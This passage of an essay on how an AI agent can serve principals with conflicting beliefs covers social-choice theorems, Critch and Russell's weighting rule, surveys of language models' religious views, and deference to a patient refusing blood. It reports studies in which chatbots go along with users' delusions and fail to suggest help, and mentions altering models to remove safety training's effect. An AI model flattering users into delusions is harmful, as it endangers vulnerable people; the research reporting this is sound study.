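Both people want the museum at any cost below 0.8, so the agent would have to value it at 0.8 or more to agree with them every time. Since *p* is between 0.1 and 0.9, this happens only if *v* is 1 and *p* is 0.9, or *v* is 0 and *p* is 0.1. In both cases the agent takes all its beliefs and values from one person.

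Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, proved a general result of this kind. They assumed that a group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs and its values only on its members' values, and that the group adopts any belief all its members share. They also required the group's choices to be Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other choice would be better for one member without being worse for another, with each judging by their own beliefs and values. The only rules for combining beliefs that meet all these conditions let a single member dictate the group's beliefs. Mongin (1995) reached a similar conclusion for an observer who maximises expected utility and respects every unanimous preference. Under certain technical conditions, some individual must dictate either the observer's probabilities or values, and under a slightly stronger unanimity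 requirement no rule exists.

According to Mongin, most writers on the subject respond by giving up the requirement to respect unanimous preferences. His own objection is that people can agree on a choice while disagreeing about every reason for it, which he calls spurious unanimity. In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to a rich neighbour. Some expect the bridge to end the old way of life and welcome that, while others love the old way of life and expect it to survive. Mongin argues that their agreement gives an outside body no reason for or against funding the bridge.

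In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) describe two gentlemen who both prefer fighting a duel to backing down because each is at least 85% sure that he will win. They cannot both be right, and society need not endorse the duel just because both want it. So Gilboa and colleagues require society to respect a unanimous preference between two options only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of each option's outcomes. This restriction removes the impossibility. They prove that society satisfies the new condition exactly when its probabilities are a linear combination of the members' probabilities and its values are a linear combination of the members' values. The averaging agent that rejected the museum therefore meets their condition.

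*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) objects that even with this repair, the restricted condition can force society to follow a unanimous preference that everyone would drop after sharing their private information, much as in the urn example. Dietrich's *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (2021) also requires the group to update its beliefs by Bayes' theorem. It finds that the group must then combine values linearly and beliefs geometrically, which brings back the veto for anyone who is certain that there are no ancestors. Letting people hold ranges of probabilities doesn't solve the problem either. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proves that a related unanimity principle conflicts with respecting people's tastes even when everyone starts from the same set of priors.

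*Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs* proposes counting unanimity only on beliefs that society considers reasonable. That may work for an investment or a flood defence. It doesn't settle the dispute over the burial ground, because the officials and the villagers disagree about whether a high credence in ancestral spirits is reasonable, and somebody would have to decide whether it is.

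The only two people concerned might also complain if an agent refused to build the museum. If they are spending their own money, their joint request seems enough to justify building it, even if their reasons for wanting it conflict. Mongin allows for something like this when he distinguishes a shared preference from a joint decision. He thinks spurious agreement is probably a problem for democratic decisions too, but not serious enough to question the people's right to decide. A vote for the museum could therefore bind the agent even if the voters' agreement isn't evidence that the museum is a good idea.

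### Letting predictions set the weights

Two papers on AI take the opposite approach and keep the full requirement to respect unanimity. In *Servant of Many Masters*, the computer scientists Critch and Russell (2017) consider a machine that acts for two principals with different beliefs and values. They ask what the machine must do for its policy (its plan for every situation it may meet) to be Pareto-optimal when each principal judges it by their own beliefs and values.

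In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always halves the cake, each gets 20. If it gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the second policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour, but a robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their values cannot follow it.

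Critch and Russell prove that a policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if, for some starting weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, the machine always chooses the action that maximises

*w*₁ × P₁(*o*) × E₁ + *w*₂ × P₂(*o*) × E₂

Here P₁(*o*) is the probability, under the first principal's prior, of everything the machine has observed so far, given its own past actions. E₁ is the value that this principal now expects from the action. The terms for the second principal work the same way. The machine uses each person's own beliefs to judge what is good for that person. As observations come in, it gives more weight to the values of whoever predicted them better. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake turns out to be red, Alice's weight becomes 0.9 and Bob's becomes 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27 and splitting it equally scores 20, so the robot gives her the whole cake.

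The villagers might expect a sign at the burial ground, such as the spring below the graves drying up within a month if surveyors enter without a rite. Suppose the villagers give this a probability of 0.6 and the officials, who know that springs sometimes dry up anyway, give it 0.2. The surveyors go in and the spring keeps running. The villagers had given this outcome 0.4 and the officials 0.8, so if the two groups started with equal weight, the ratio of the villagers' weight to the officials' becomes 1 to 2. Five such failures in a row would make it 1 to 32. If the spring had dried up the first time, the ratio would have become 3 to 1.

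If the two sides want the same things and differ only about the facts, the rule reduces to linear pooling with weights that change. The changing weights fix the problem that linear pooling had with new evidence. In the earlier example, the pooled credence after the event was either 0.54 or 0.89, depending on the order of the steps. With changing weights, it is 0.89 in either order.

Under this rule, if the two sides also have different values, the villagers who were wrong about the spring lose influence over everything the agent does for them, including where it puts a clinic. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, notes that the agent behaves as if one hidden fact determined both how the world works and whose values are correct, and that people often regard such a mixture of "is" and "ought" as a mistake. He presents the mixture as a consequence of Pareto-optimality,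 which does not imply that better forecasters have better values.

### Claims that never shift the weights

The rule depends on what the agent observes, so it can't change the ratio between the two sides when both expect the same observations. If the villagers believe only in silent ancestors, they and the officials give the same probability to a running spring, a dry one and everything else the agent might record. Both terms of the ratio then change by the same factor, so a ratio of 1 to 1 is still 1 to 1 after a century.

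The route therefore depends on the starting weights. If the two sides agree that *L* is 20 and hold credences of 0.9 and 0.01, the agent takes the detour when the villagers start with more than about a third of the weight. Critch and Russell's theorem does not determine how large that share should be. As Critch points out, a machine that serves one principal and ignores the other is also Pareto-optimal.

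The weights can still move for reasons unrelated to the ancestors. If the officials' engineers forecast landslides better than the villagers do, the officials gain weight and the AI protects the silent ancestors less. The theorem assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs from the start and no longer want to change their own. Villagers who trusted the engineers about landslides would adopt their forecasts before signing and so keep their weight, but villagers who distrusted the officials on every subject would keep losing weight as the engineers' forecasts proved better.

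### Whether principals would accept the rule

Both sides have a reason to sign, since each expects to gain. In the example of the spring, the villagers think they have a 60% chance of getting three quarters of the weight and a 40% chance of getting one third, for an expected share of 58%. The officials, using their own probabilities, also expect 58%, though the two shares can't both rise. Critch illustrates the appeal with a religious disagreement. Alice is 90% sure that the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse will appear tomorrow, and Bob is 80% sure that they won't. Alice can ask the machine to favour her values if the Horsemen appear and Bob's if they don't, and both will be happy with the bargain tonight.

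Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, question whether such bargains are improvements. People who trade because their tastes differ can both gain, since tastes cannot be wrong, but if they trade only because their beliefs conflict, at least one of them may be mistaken. Under their stricter test, there must also be a single set of beliefs that would make the deal attractive to everyone. The cake bet fails this test because Alice prefers the bet to half a cake only if the probability of red is above two thirds, and Bob only if it is below one third. The museum fails for the same reason.

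Even people who like a contract's terms may not keep to them. Critch and Russell recommend making the bets in a contract explicit, provided that the principals stay willing to uphold it after the bets are settled. Villagers who have lost most of their weight in the decision because a spring kept running will still believe that their ancestors are in the ground, so they would have good reason to sit down in front of the diggers. Some may refuse the contract from the beginning because they think it shameful to stake an ancestor's rest on a forecast.

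The rule also rewards some kinds of dishonesty, and Critch lists the temptation to misreport beliefs as an open problem. At the burial ground, a village could raise its stated credence in silent ancestors from 0.5 to 0.99 at no risk, since no observation would count against it. Predicting a sign is risky, so a believer's safest strategy is to claim as much as possible about the dead and nothing about the spring. The officials can exaggerate in the other direction by reporting a credence of zero.

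Critch leaves the starting weights to negotiation, in which each side compares the offer with what it could get by walking away. The villagers' one advantage is that they know where the oldest graves are. Critch suggests that a principal might give up some weight in exchange for information, so the officials might give up some of theirs for a map of the graves. If the talks fail, the officials can plan the road without the agent, and the villagers can go to court or block the site. A village with no lawyer and few votes would begin with a small share of the weight, and if its ancestors are silent, its belief in them would never increase that share.

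## What current AI models say about God, souls and the afterlife

An agent that plans roads will probably run on a language model whose training has already shaped how it answers questions about the dead, whether or not the developer considered the subject. If the developer ends up setting the agent's credence that spirits exist, those answers are the likely starting point. Researchers have begun to study them with the questionnaires that pollsters and psychologists give to people.

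### Mostly secular answers

In June 2026 *The Economist* put questions from the World Values Survey to 25 leading models. Researchers use the survey, which has polled people in more than 100 countries since 1981, to place countries on one scale from traditional to secular values and another from concern with security to concern with personal freedom. Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026), a post on the biologist Jerry Coyne's blog, quotes the results at length. Most models' answers placed them on the secular and personal-freedom sides, like the Western democracies, but further along both scales than those countries. The exception was Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, whose answers favored personal freedom as much as the other models' did but were more traditional than those of nearly every country.

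The traditional end of the scale also includes attitudes such as national pride, so a secular score doesn't amount to disbelief in God. A model's training text affects its score. Talkie, which was trained only on text from before 1931, answers that God is extremely important and that it is very proud to be a citizen of Great Britain. But training text can't be the whole explanation, because two models from the same Chinese company, DeepSeek, scored far apart on the secular scale.

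Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave two questionnaires to eight models from six companies, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. One questionnaire measures how good, safe, enticing and alive a person takes the world to be, each on a scale from 0 to 5. The "Alive" scale comes closest to religion, with questions such as whether everything happens for a reason and on purpose, and whether the universe needs the respondent for something important. A sample of 5,171 people, mostly American, averaged 3.01 on this scale. The models as a group scored below people on all four scales, with the widest gap on Alive. Rewording the questions hardly changed the scores, which makes it unlikely that the answers were memorized.

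A low Alive score doesn't imply disbelief in souls. A villager could be sure that a spirit lives in the river and still think that most events happen for no reason. A model could also score low because there are fairly good grounds for doubting that the universe needs a piece of software.

To find out where the low scores come from, Lopez-Sola and colleagues compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The base model, which only predicts how text written by people continues, scored within the human range on Alive, while the version with post-training scored below that range. This suggests that post-training changed the answers, though the comparison covers only one pair of models and one of the two questionnaires. The base model's agreement that everything happens for a reason is also only a prediction of how a person would answer.

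The other questionnaire offers 119 positions on 42 questions about knowledge, morality, human nature and the universe. The eight models were unanimous every time on 53 of the positions, either for or against. They all agreed, for example, that the highest state of human consciousness goes beyond the individual ego, as in mystical experiences. Most of the disagreement was about a few questions, some of which are relevant to the burial ground. The models differed over whether morality comes from something beyond humanity, such as a divine being or a cosmic order, and over whether looking for underlying mechanisms is the best way to understand complex things. They also differed over whether people can change the world through prayer, ritual or magic, which a man assumes when he makes offerings so that his grandparents will protect the family.

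The questionnaire offers four answers about God: an impersonal force, a personal being, something unknown and perhaps unknowable, or nothing. It offers only two about the nature of the universe, that a spiritual dimension is real or that nothing exists except ordinary matter and energy. Neither question was among the five that divided the models most. But the answers about the universe changed with the system prompt, a standing instruction that a developer can give a model before a conversation starts. When it read only "You are a philosopher", the models shifted toward a spiritual dimension, and this was the largest shift the prompt produced. About half of human philosophers favour physicalism about the mind, so the prompt may evoke a popular image of philosophers rather than their actual views.

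### Ghosts, God and the afterlife in three small models

Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, asked more specific questions. Their subjects were Meta's Llama 3 8B and two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, all of them small, freely available models from 2024. They compared each model as released with two altered versions, one without the effect of safety training and one with a stronger internal tendency to claim consciousness. These are the averages over the three models, beside those of American respondents where Kim and colleagues give them:

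| Question and scale | As released | Safety effect removed | Consciousness strengthened | Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there life after death? (−1 to +1) | −0.73 | −0.07 | +0.53 | +0.61 |
| Belief in God (−1 to +1) | +0.03 | +0.33 | +0.52 | +0.58 |
| Do 13 supernatural things exist? (0 to 3) | 1.20 | 1.63 | 2.11 | |
| Do you have a soul? (0 to 10) | 2.35 | 4.83 | 7.43 | |
| Do natural things, such as mountains, have minds? (0 to 10) | 2.26 | 4.33 | 6.99 | 2.36 |
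| Does technology have a mind? (0 to 10) | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 | 1.86 |

The models as released differ from Americans most sharply on life after death. About 80% of the Americans said yes, while the models gave "yes" a probability of about 14%, assuming their score counts "yes" as +1 and "no" as −1. Kim and colleagues conclude that safety training, which among other things teaches models not to call themselves conscious, also suppresses harmless spiritual beliefs that much of humanity holds. They leave open whether the models' denial of consciousness causes them to express less belief in these other things.

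Some of the measurements are questionable. The instructions for the question on life after death allowed the model to pick the neutral option if it had reservations, but the only options were yes and no. The main text describes the question on God as a six-point scale up to certainty that God exists, but the supplement lists only four answers. One of them, "I believe in God now, and I always have", doesn't suit a language model, which had no childhood. The smaller Gemma scored 5.00 on this question in all three versions, so the change on the six-point scale comes entirely from the other two models.

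The 13 supernatural things are also scored on two scales. On one, the four answers from "definitely does not exist" to "definitely does exist" count as 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the models as released average 1.20. On the other, they count as 0, 1, 3 and 4, and the average is 1.90. Only the two answers that express belief score differently, by one point each, so the gap of 0.70 would mean that 70% of the answers expressed belief. Those answers score at least 2 on the first scale, so the average there would have to be at least 1.40, not 1.20. The two figures therefore can't both describe the same set of answers, and only the direction of the change seems safe to rely on.

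The list includes ghosts and communication with the dead, but also vampires, astrology, the Loch Ness monster and hypnotism, which hospitals use. The models as released made sensible distinctions among these, rating hypnotism at 1.82, communication with the dead at 1.27, ghosts at 1.23 and vampires at 0.84, where 1 means "probably does not exist". After Kim and colleagues strengthened the tendency to claim consciousness, all 13 items scored between 2.05 and 2.16. The models now rated witches, werewolves and the Loch Ness monster as "probably" existing, with scores close to hypnotism's. This looks more like a readiness to say yes than a recovered belief in spirits.

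The last two rows of the table show the same pattern. The models as released already agreed with the American sample about mountains, oceans and trees, which matter most to anyone who believes in the spirits of places. Both alterations moved the models well away from the sample on these and on technology, which includes whether a television set has emotions. The altered models did come closer to Americans across 95 survey questions overall, 42 of them on religion. So the paper's title is accurate for many questions, but an agent altered in this way would be a poor judge of which supernatural claims deserve more credence.

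Removing the effect of safety training may work similarly. That training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, and a model that no longer refuses them may also have lost a more general caution that led it to answer "no" or "probably not" on a questionnaire.

### From answers to credences

The 14% is the probability that the models answer "yes", not their credence in an afterlife. A person who thinks life after death is 30% likely, and who has to choose between yes and no, will say no every time. A model's probability could also be split between the two words for reasons unrelated to the afterlife, such as ambiguity about what sort of respondent it is supposed to be. The American figure isn't a credence either. It is the share of people who say yes, some of whom may be nearly certain and others barely persuaded. A model that matched this figure exactly would say yes four times in five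 and no otherwise, while an individual believer or doubter would give the same answer each time.

Forced-choice questions leave out most of the information the road planner needs. An agent with a credence of 0.4 in a spiritual dimension and one with a credence of 0.0001 would both answer that only matter and energy exist. A credence below 1% can be enough to justify the detour around the burial ground, so a similar difference in credence in related claims about the ancestors could decide the route.

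A credence should also stay the same when nothing relevant has changed. On the questionnaire of 119 positions, Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that a model picked a different set of answers than it had before about 13% of the time, while two different models picked different sets 22% of the time. This shows some stability, but the role in the prompt could undo it. Telling the models that they were a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes raised their scores on Alive, though that role provides no evidence about the purposes of the universe. If the answers an AI agent planning a road gives about the dead depend on whether its prompt calls it a planner or a philosopher, whoever writes the prompt has some influence over what happens to the graves.

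The same applies to the question about having a soul. In the released versions, Llama's answer was 5.86 out of 10 and the larger Gemma model's was 0.00. Strengthening the consciousness tendency raised Gemma's answer to 6.63. Because an outside intervention caused this change, it isn't evidence about souls.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues use "belief" in a modest sense, in which a model has a belief if treating it as having that belief helps explain and predict what it does. Testing for belief in this sense requires giving an agent decisions to make as well as surveying it. Researchers could use the abandoned burial ground, where no villager is left to grieve, and raise the cost of the detour until the agent stopped choosing it. This would reveal only the product *pL*, because an agent that is almost sure there are no ancestors but thinks their suffering would be terrible behaves like one that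 is less sure and less worried. Asking the agent directly for *p* and for the probability that anyone survives death would at least show whether the two probabilities are consistent.

### Leaving religion out

A model can also leave religion out of its answers, whatever it would say if asked about it. Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) call this "omissive bias" in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, and built the AllFaith benchmark to test for it. They asked 27 models 150 questions that aren't about religion but that religion could help to answer, such as "How to practice forgiveness?" or "How can I save my marriage from infidelity?" Another model gave credit for any mention of a religion, a religious practice or a religious leader. The average score was 0.084, or about one answer in twelve. One version of Grok mentioned religion noticeably more often.

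For comparison, 1,125 Americans rated how much they would expect an answer to refer to religion. The average rating was near the middle of the scale, "maybe". People who described themselves as more religious gave higher ratings, but non-religious people also considered religion moderately relevant.

The gap between people and models is partly due to how Wingate and colleagues chose the questions. They started with 343 and kept the 150 with the greatest mismatch between what people expected and what models did. One answer in twelve is therefore the rate on the questions where models fall furthest short, and it shouldn't be quoted as the rate for everyday advice. The survey also asked people to imagine the questions coming up "in conversation between two ordinary people". Unlike a chatbot at the start of a conversation, a friend usually knows whether the other person prays. CEFE-AI's *Multi-University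 Consortium Launches First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* (2026), the press release for the project, presents the survey results as a finding about what users expect from AI.

Some of the scoring is also debatable. One model answered the question "How old is the universe?" with 13.8 billion years and no creation story, and got no credit. Wingate and colleagues present another reply as an answer without religion, although it suggested that someone who regretted a year of mistakes talk to a "spiritual advisor", among others. They also contradict themselves about grief, listing it in one passage among the topics where models mention religion most and in another among those where they mention it least.

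CEFE-AI, the consortium behind the benchmark, acknowledges its stake in the subject. Its researchers work at four religiously affiliated universities: Brigham Young, Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva. According to Church News' *Do AI models omit religion?* (2026), Gerrit Gong, an apostle of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, introduced the results in a speech in Athens. The consortium's stake is a reason to examine the method closely, but it doesn't refute the finding that models leave religion out. Wingate and colleagues are careful not to call this omission hostility to religion.

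In the burial ground case, there is a real risk that the agent never raises the ancestors. Suppose the officials ask for the cheapest safe route and don't mention the village. Even if the agent assigns a reasonable probability that the ancestors still exist, it could write a report on gradients and drainage that leaves them out. It would not calculate *pL* for the ancestors because the table would have no row for them.

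The consortium also tested what models say to people who are thinking of changing their religion. It collected 3,640 responses from 20 models. Christianity Daily's *Study Finds AI Models Most Favor Agnosticism* reports that the models encouraged the move about 45% of the time overall, but the rate depended heavily on the destination:

| Destination | Responses in favour |
|---|---|
| Agnosticism | 70% |
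| Baha'i faith | 63% |
| Catholicism | 61% |
| Evangelical Protestantism | 33% |
| Sunni Islam | 32% |
| Jehovah's Witnesses | 3.1% |

These rates aren't credences. Catholicism and the Baha'i faith make incompatible claims about later prophets, so their probabilities can't total more than 100%, but the two rates add up to 124%. The models may be responding to how welcoming or strict each group seems, or to its reputation in their training text. One recorded reply, "Yes, you should join", is advice about how to live, but a user could easily take it as an opinion about what is true. A model that steers thousands of people away from one faith and toward another also affects religion, whatever its credences are.

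### What the developers ask for

Anthropic publishes a long constitution on how its Claude models should behave, and OpenAI publishes a similar document called the Model Spec. Wingate and colleagues read both and found almost no mention of religion, so what an assistant should say about souls has to follow from general rules about honesty and fairness.

Under the January 2026 version of Claude's constitution, published by Anthropic, Claude should be calibrated. It should follow evidence and sound reasoning, even when official bodies disagree, and express neither more nor less confidence than it has. Weather forecasts can be checked for calibration by seeing whether it rained on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. Claims about the spirits of dead ancestors can't be checked this way, but the rule can still rule out some answers. A model would be overconfident if it said science had proved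 that the dead are gone, or if it told villagers that their ancestors were certainly present.

The constitution also asks Claude to behave somewhat like a judge or a civil servant who serves people on all sides. When informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, Claude should by default give balanced information and not volunteer its own opinion. Where the evidence is clear, it should speak plainly. The existence of God is a fairly good example of an open question, but some claims about spirits are not. For example, if a healer says that a rite will cure an infection without antibiotics, a model can report the evidence about infections without discussing spirits.

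Another rule is that explaining what a religious teaching means to its believers doesn't count as endorsing it, provided the context makes clear that the answer presumes the believers' framework. Similarly, an assistant can explain what a tarot card stands for without discussing whether tarot works. If a villager asks which offering suits his grandfather's angry spirit, the assistant can simply describe the local custom. If he then asks whether his grandfather is really angry, he is asking about the truth of the framework itself, and the assistant should answer honestly. The rule is harder to apply to an AI agent that takes actions. When the agent moves a road because "the ancestors would object", it is no longer explaining a teaching, and the officials are entitled to know whether it is reporting the villagers' view or relying on its own.

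OpenAI's Model Spec asks the assistant to take an objective point of view by default. On disputed matters, the assistant should describe the significant positions fairly, in their strongest versions, and give them attention in proportion to both their acceptance and their evidential support. The Model Spec doesn't specify which should take priority when the two conflict. They agree on most factual topics, but belief in an afterlife is the majority view in most countries, while the direct evidence for it is thin. A model would therefore give survival after death most of the space if it went by acceptance, but rather little if it went by evidence.

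Religious leaders object that they had little part in shaping these models. Mint's *AI is changing religion and religions are trying to change AI*, a reprint from *The Economist*, reports that laboratories in Silicon Valley and China are building the leading models "without much religious input". It quotes Pope Leo XIV, who argued in his first encyclical that technology takes on the characteristics of the people who devise, finance, regulate and use it. Anthropic did take comments on its constitution from outside experts, and named theology among the fields it expected to draw on for later versions. OpenAI asked about a thousand people around the world to judge model answers and compared their views with the Model Spec. Neither exercise was close to asking a community what it believes about its own dead.

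Some believers have built their own assistants instead. Magisterium AI answers from a library of Catholic doctrine and scholarship, and its maker claims millions of users in 190 countries. Ansari does something similar for Muslims. These products avoid part of the difficulty because their users know which religious framework the answers will follow. The same approach would be less useful for an agent that has to serve both villagers and officials.

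### When a chatbot agrees too easily

Critics fault models for being too secular or too quiet, but an agreeable model can also do harm. Waleed Kadous, who developed Ansari, told *The Economist* that models tend to flatter the user and ignore the user's community, so believers may drift toward a private version of their faith. Beth Singler, who studies religion and AI at the University of Zurich, describes "religious improvisation", in which people who talk intensely with chatbots form loose new faiths. One group, Theta Noir, is waiting for a superintelligence with godlike powers to give humanity a "great upgrade".

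A few people become ill as a result. Dohnány and colleagues describe how this happens in *Technological folie à deux* (2025). A user voices an odd belief, and the chatbot adapts to the conversation by going along with it. The reply makes the user more confident, and the user's next message leads the chatbot to go along even further. People with some mental illnesses are at greater risk, because they may weigh evidence differently and have fewer friends to contradict them.

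*The Psychogenic Machine* (Yeung et al., 2025) tested eight models on 16 scripted conversations in which an imaginary user gradually slides into a delusion, such as believing he has a messianic mission. The models tended to go along with the user. In about 40% of the runs, they never suggested getting help or took any other protective step, and they did worse when the user only hinted at the delusion. Those models are now more than a year old, and developers have worked on the problem since. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI added delusions and mania to its Model Spec, advising models to acknowledge a person's feelings without reinforcing ungrounded beliefs.

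Models can also drift into spiritual language without a vulnerable user. Lopez-Sola and colleagues had two copies of the same model exchange 60 messages about anything they chose. Four of the seven models tested usually ended in meditative or mystical language. Claude Sonnet 4.5 closed one conversation "in profound gratitude and peaceful silence". After such conversations, the models were more inclined to say that nature is conscious. They were also more likely to answer dangerous questions safely, so the drift is not a general breakdown of their training. But a lonely person who had a long conversation like this would get little resistance to the idea that something sacred was happening in it.

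Developers have a reason for the training that Kim and colleagues criticise. Chatbots that claim to be conscious can feed delusions in some users, as Kim and colleagues point out, and one purpose of the training is to stop those claims. If the training also makes models too doubtful about ghosts, strengthening their claims to consciousness would be a risky way to correct that.

### Doubt that does not confirm a delusion

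An assistant can't separate delusions from religion by asking which beliefs are improbable, and psychiatrists don't do this either. Their standard definition of a delusion has long excluded beliefs that a person's culture or religion ordinarily accepts. By that definition, the villagers aren't deluded about their ancestors, even if ancestral spirits don't exist, and a widow who feels her dead husband in the room isn't deluded either. The Welsh doctor Dewi Rees interviewed almost 300 widowed people for a 1971 study, and nearly half had sensed the presence of their dead spouse. Most of them found it comforting. An assistant that warned such a widow about psychosis would be unkind and usually mistaken.

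Suppose a man writes that his dead father is sending him messages through the chatbot and wants him to stop taking his medication. An assistant that follows the regularity rule can't assign zero probability to any of this. "I can't rule that out" would be literally true, but it would be a terrible answer because the man would take it as a yes.

The assistant can avoid this by separating its uncertainty about an afterlife from its judgment about the messages. Suppose, for illustration, that it gives a 10% probability that people survive death, a 10% probability that the dead can influence the living if they do survive, and a one in ten thousand probability that this father chose this chatbot's words if both are true. Multiplied together, these come to one in a million. The assistant can honestly say in the same reply that thoughtful people disagree about whether the dead live on and that the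 messages are not from his father. People ordinarily say that something is not true when it is extremely unlikely, even if its probability isn't exactly zero.

The assistant is also in an unusually good position to explain the evidence. It produces its replies from the words the man types, and it would have produced much the same replies if his father had ceased to exist. So the messages, however many there are, should not change how likely he thinks it is that his father still exists. A hundred agreeable replies from one program are no more independent than the accounts of a hundred villagers who learned a story from the same teacher.

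What he might do because of the belief matters more than whether it is true. The advice not to stop the medication without talking to his doctor is right at any plausible probability that spirits exist, so the assistant can give it without first winning an argument about the afterlife. It can ask how he has been sleeping and whether someone close to him knows about the messages. It can also take his grief seriously, since the grief is real whether or not spirits exist. It should be more careful when the belief is new, when nobody around him shares it, or when it includes a special mission for him.

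The road agent might face a milder case. If a villager asks whether the ancestors are angry about the survey, it can explain what the elders say about this, suggest that he ask them, and admit that its measurements don't bear on the question. If he asks whether the ancestors are speaking through it, it should say no.

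## Acting on people's beliefs without sharing them

A man who asks whether his dead father is speaking through a chatbot wants to know what is true, but most people whose requests involve souls or spirits want something done. A widow wants a reminder to pray for her husband, and villagers want a road to go round a hill they associate with ancestral spirits. An AI can act on both requests without believing in souls or spirits if it defers, that is, if it lets someone else's belief or decision replace its own. It can defer in belief, in values or only in action, and the choice among these can reverse what it does.

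### Belief, values and action

A patient defers to a radiologist in belief when she accepts his opinion that the shadow on her scan is harmless. A decorator defers to a client in values when he paints the hall orange because the client loves the color, but he relies on his own knowledge of which paint will last. A footballer defers to a referee in action when he plays on after the referee disallows his goal, even if he is certain it was good.

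At the burial ground, an agent that deferred in belief would raise its credence that the ancestors' spirits exist from perhaps 1% to the villagers' 90%. If it deferred in values, it would accept the villagers' view of how terrible harm to an ancestor would be, but multiply that harm by its own 1% credence. If it deferred in action, it would let the villagers decide what happens to the ground, or at least give them a strong say, without changing its own credence or its own view of the harm.

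Adopting each user's beliefs makes little sense as a general policy for an AI with many users. An assistant that helped a Christian and then a Muslim would have to believe that Jesus is God and then stop believing it. It can count each person's testimony as evidence, but then it is forming its own opinion. It can also use a person's credence only when acting for that person, which is consistent because it doesn't have to change its own beliefs.

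### A patient who refuses blood

Jehovah's Witnesses believe that the Bible forbids Christians to take blood, and most of them refuse transfusions even when they may die. Suppose a hospital's AI advises on the care of a Witness who is bleeding heavily. She values survival at 10 units and the loss of eternal life at −1,000, and she thinks there is a 0.9 probability that a transfusion would forfeit eternal life. The AI thinks the probability is 0.001. For simplicity, assume that she will live with the transfusion and die without it, and that refusing it has a value of zero.

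| Whose values | Whose beliefs | Value of the transfusion |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's | The AI's | 10 − 0.001 × 1,000 = +9 |
| The patient's | The patient's | 10 − 0.9 × 1,000 = −890 |

An AI that defers only to her values therefore favours the treatment that she is desperate to avoid. It agrees that losing eternal life would be a hundred times as bad as survival would be good, but it disagrees with her about how likely the treatment is to cost her eternal life. It would favour refusing treatment if it put that probability above 1%.

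Hospitals normally decide such cases by a rule of consent rather than by expected value. Nobody may give a transfusion to a competent adult who refuses it. To apply the rule, the staff have to know that she understands she may die, can think clearly and isn't being forced. They don't need the 0.9 or the 0.001, and they would have to respect her refusal even if she simply disliked the idea of a stranger's blood. Many Witnesses carry a card refusing blood in case they are unconscious. In 1990, an appeal court in Ontario upheld damages of $20,000 against a doctor who had ignored such a card, although his transfusions may well have saved the woman's life.

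The AI estimates that the rule loses 9 units each time a patient like this one refuses. It has good grounds for its estimate of her chances of survival, but its probability of 0.001 rests mostly on a prior about what God would punish, which no observation has tested. That probability is therefore a weak basis for overruling someone about her own body. Jehovah's Witnesses might also avoid a hospital if they expected it to overrule them.

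Hospital staff can respect a patient's right to refuse treatment and still correct mistakes that can be checked. If a Jehovah's Witness refuses a transfusion because she thinks the hospital's blood comes from animals, the staff should tell her that it doesn't. They should also mention machines that collect a patient's own blood during surgery and return it, which some Witnesses accept.

### Whose beliefs should judge the AI's actions

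Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, discussed the general form of this problem in *Policy Alignment* (2018). He argued that an AI could know a person's utility function exactly, try to maximise it, and still not be aligned with that person. If *x* is a possible action, *s* a state of the world that might result and *U* the person's utility function, the usual approach, called value learning, leads the AI to choose the action with the highest

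Σ Pₐ(*s* | *x*) × *U*(*s*)

where Pₐ stands for the AI's probabilities. What Demski calls policy alignment replaces them with the human's probabilities, Pₕ:

Σ Pₕ(*s* | *x*) × *U*(*s*)

For the patient, the first sum is +9 and the second is −890. Critch and Russell's machine for several principals uses the second kind of sum for each principal. Demski says the idea came from a conversation with Critch.

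One of his reasons is that a person's choices don't reveal where her beliefs end and her values begin. It makes no difference to her decisions whether she thinks an event very improbable or cares very little about what happens if it occurs. The patient's refusal fits all of these combinations equally well:

| Her probability of losing eternal life | Value of that loss | Transfusion by her beliefs | Transfusion by the AI's beliefs |
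|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −1,000 | −890 | +9 |
| 0.09 | −10,000 | −890 | 0 |
| 0.009 | −100,000 | −890 | −90 |

A value learner would have to find out which row is correct, because its advice depends on the answer. Asking her how sure she is might help, but few people have put a number on their chance of eternal life. Demski points to a theorem by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker to argue that even a full record of someone's choices would not fully separate their probabilities from their utilities. A policy-aligned AI doesn't need to separate them, because it uses the two together.

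Demski's clearest example is a plan that the AI expects to go very well and people expect to go very badly, with no time to test who is right. The value learner carries out the plan, but the policy-aligned AI does not. He admits that a sensible value learner might have set up safeguards earlier, since people want a part in big decisions about their future.

One objection is that human beliefs are often poor, so an AI limited to them would waste its intelligence. One commenter wanted an AI because it could reach good outcomes in ways he could not foresee. Demski answered that an AI working from its owner's beliefs can still search for plans she would never think of, and can use any source she trusts more than herself. The patient presumably trusts the hospital's software to calculate a dose of painkiller, so it should use its own figures for that, but it should use her beliefs about eternal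 life because she doesn't trust it on that subject.

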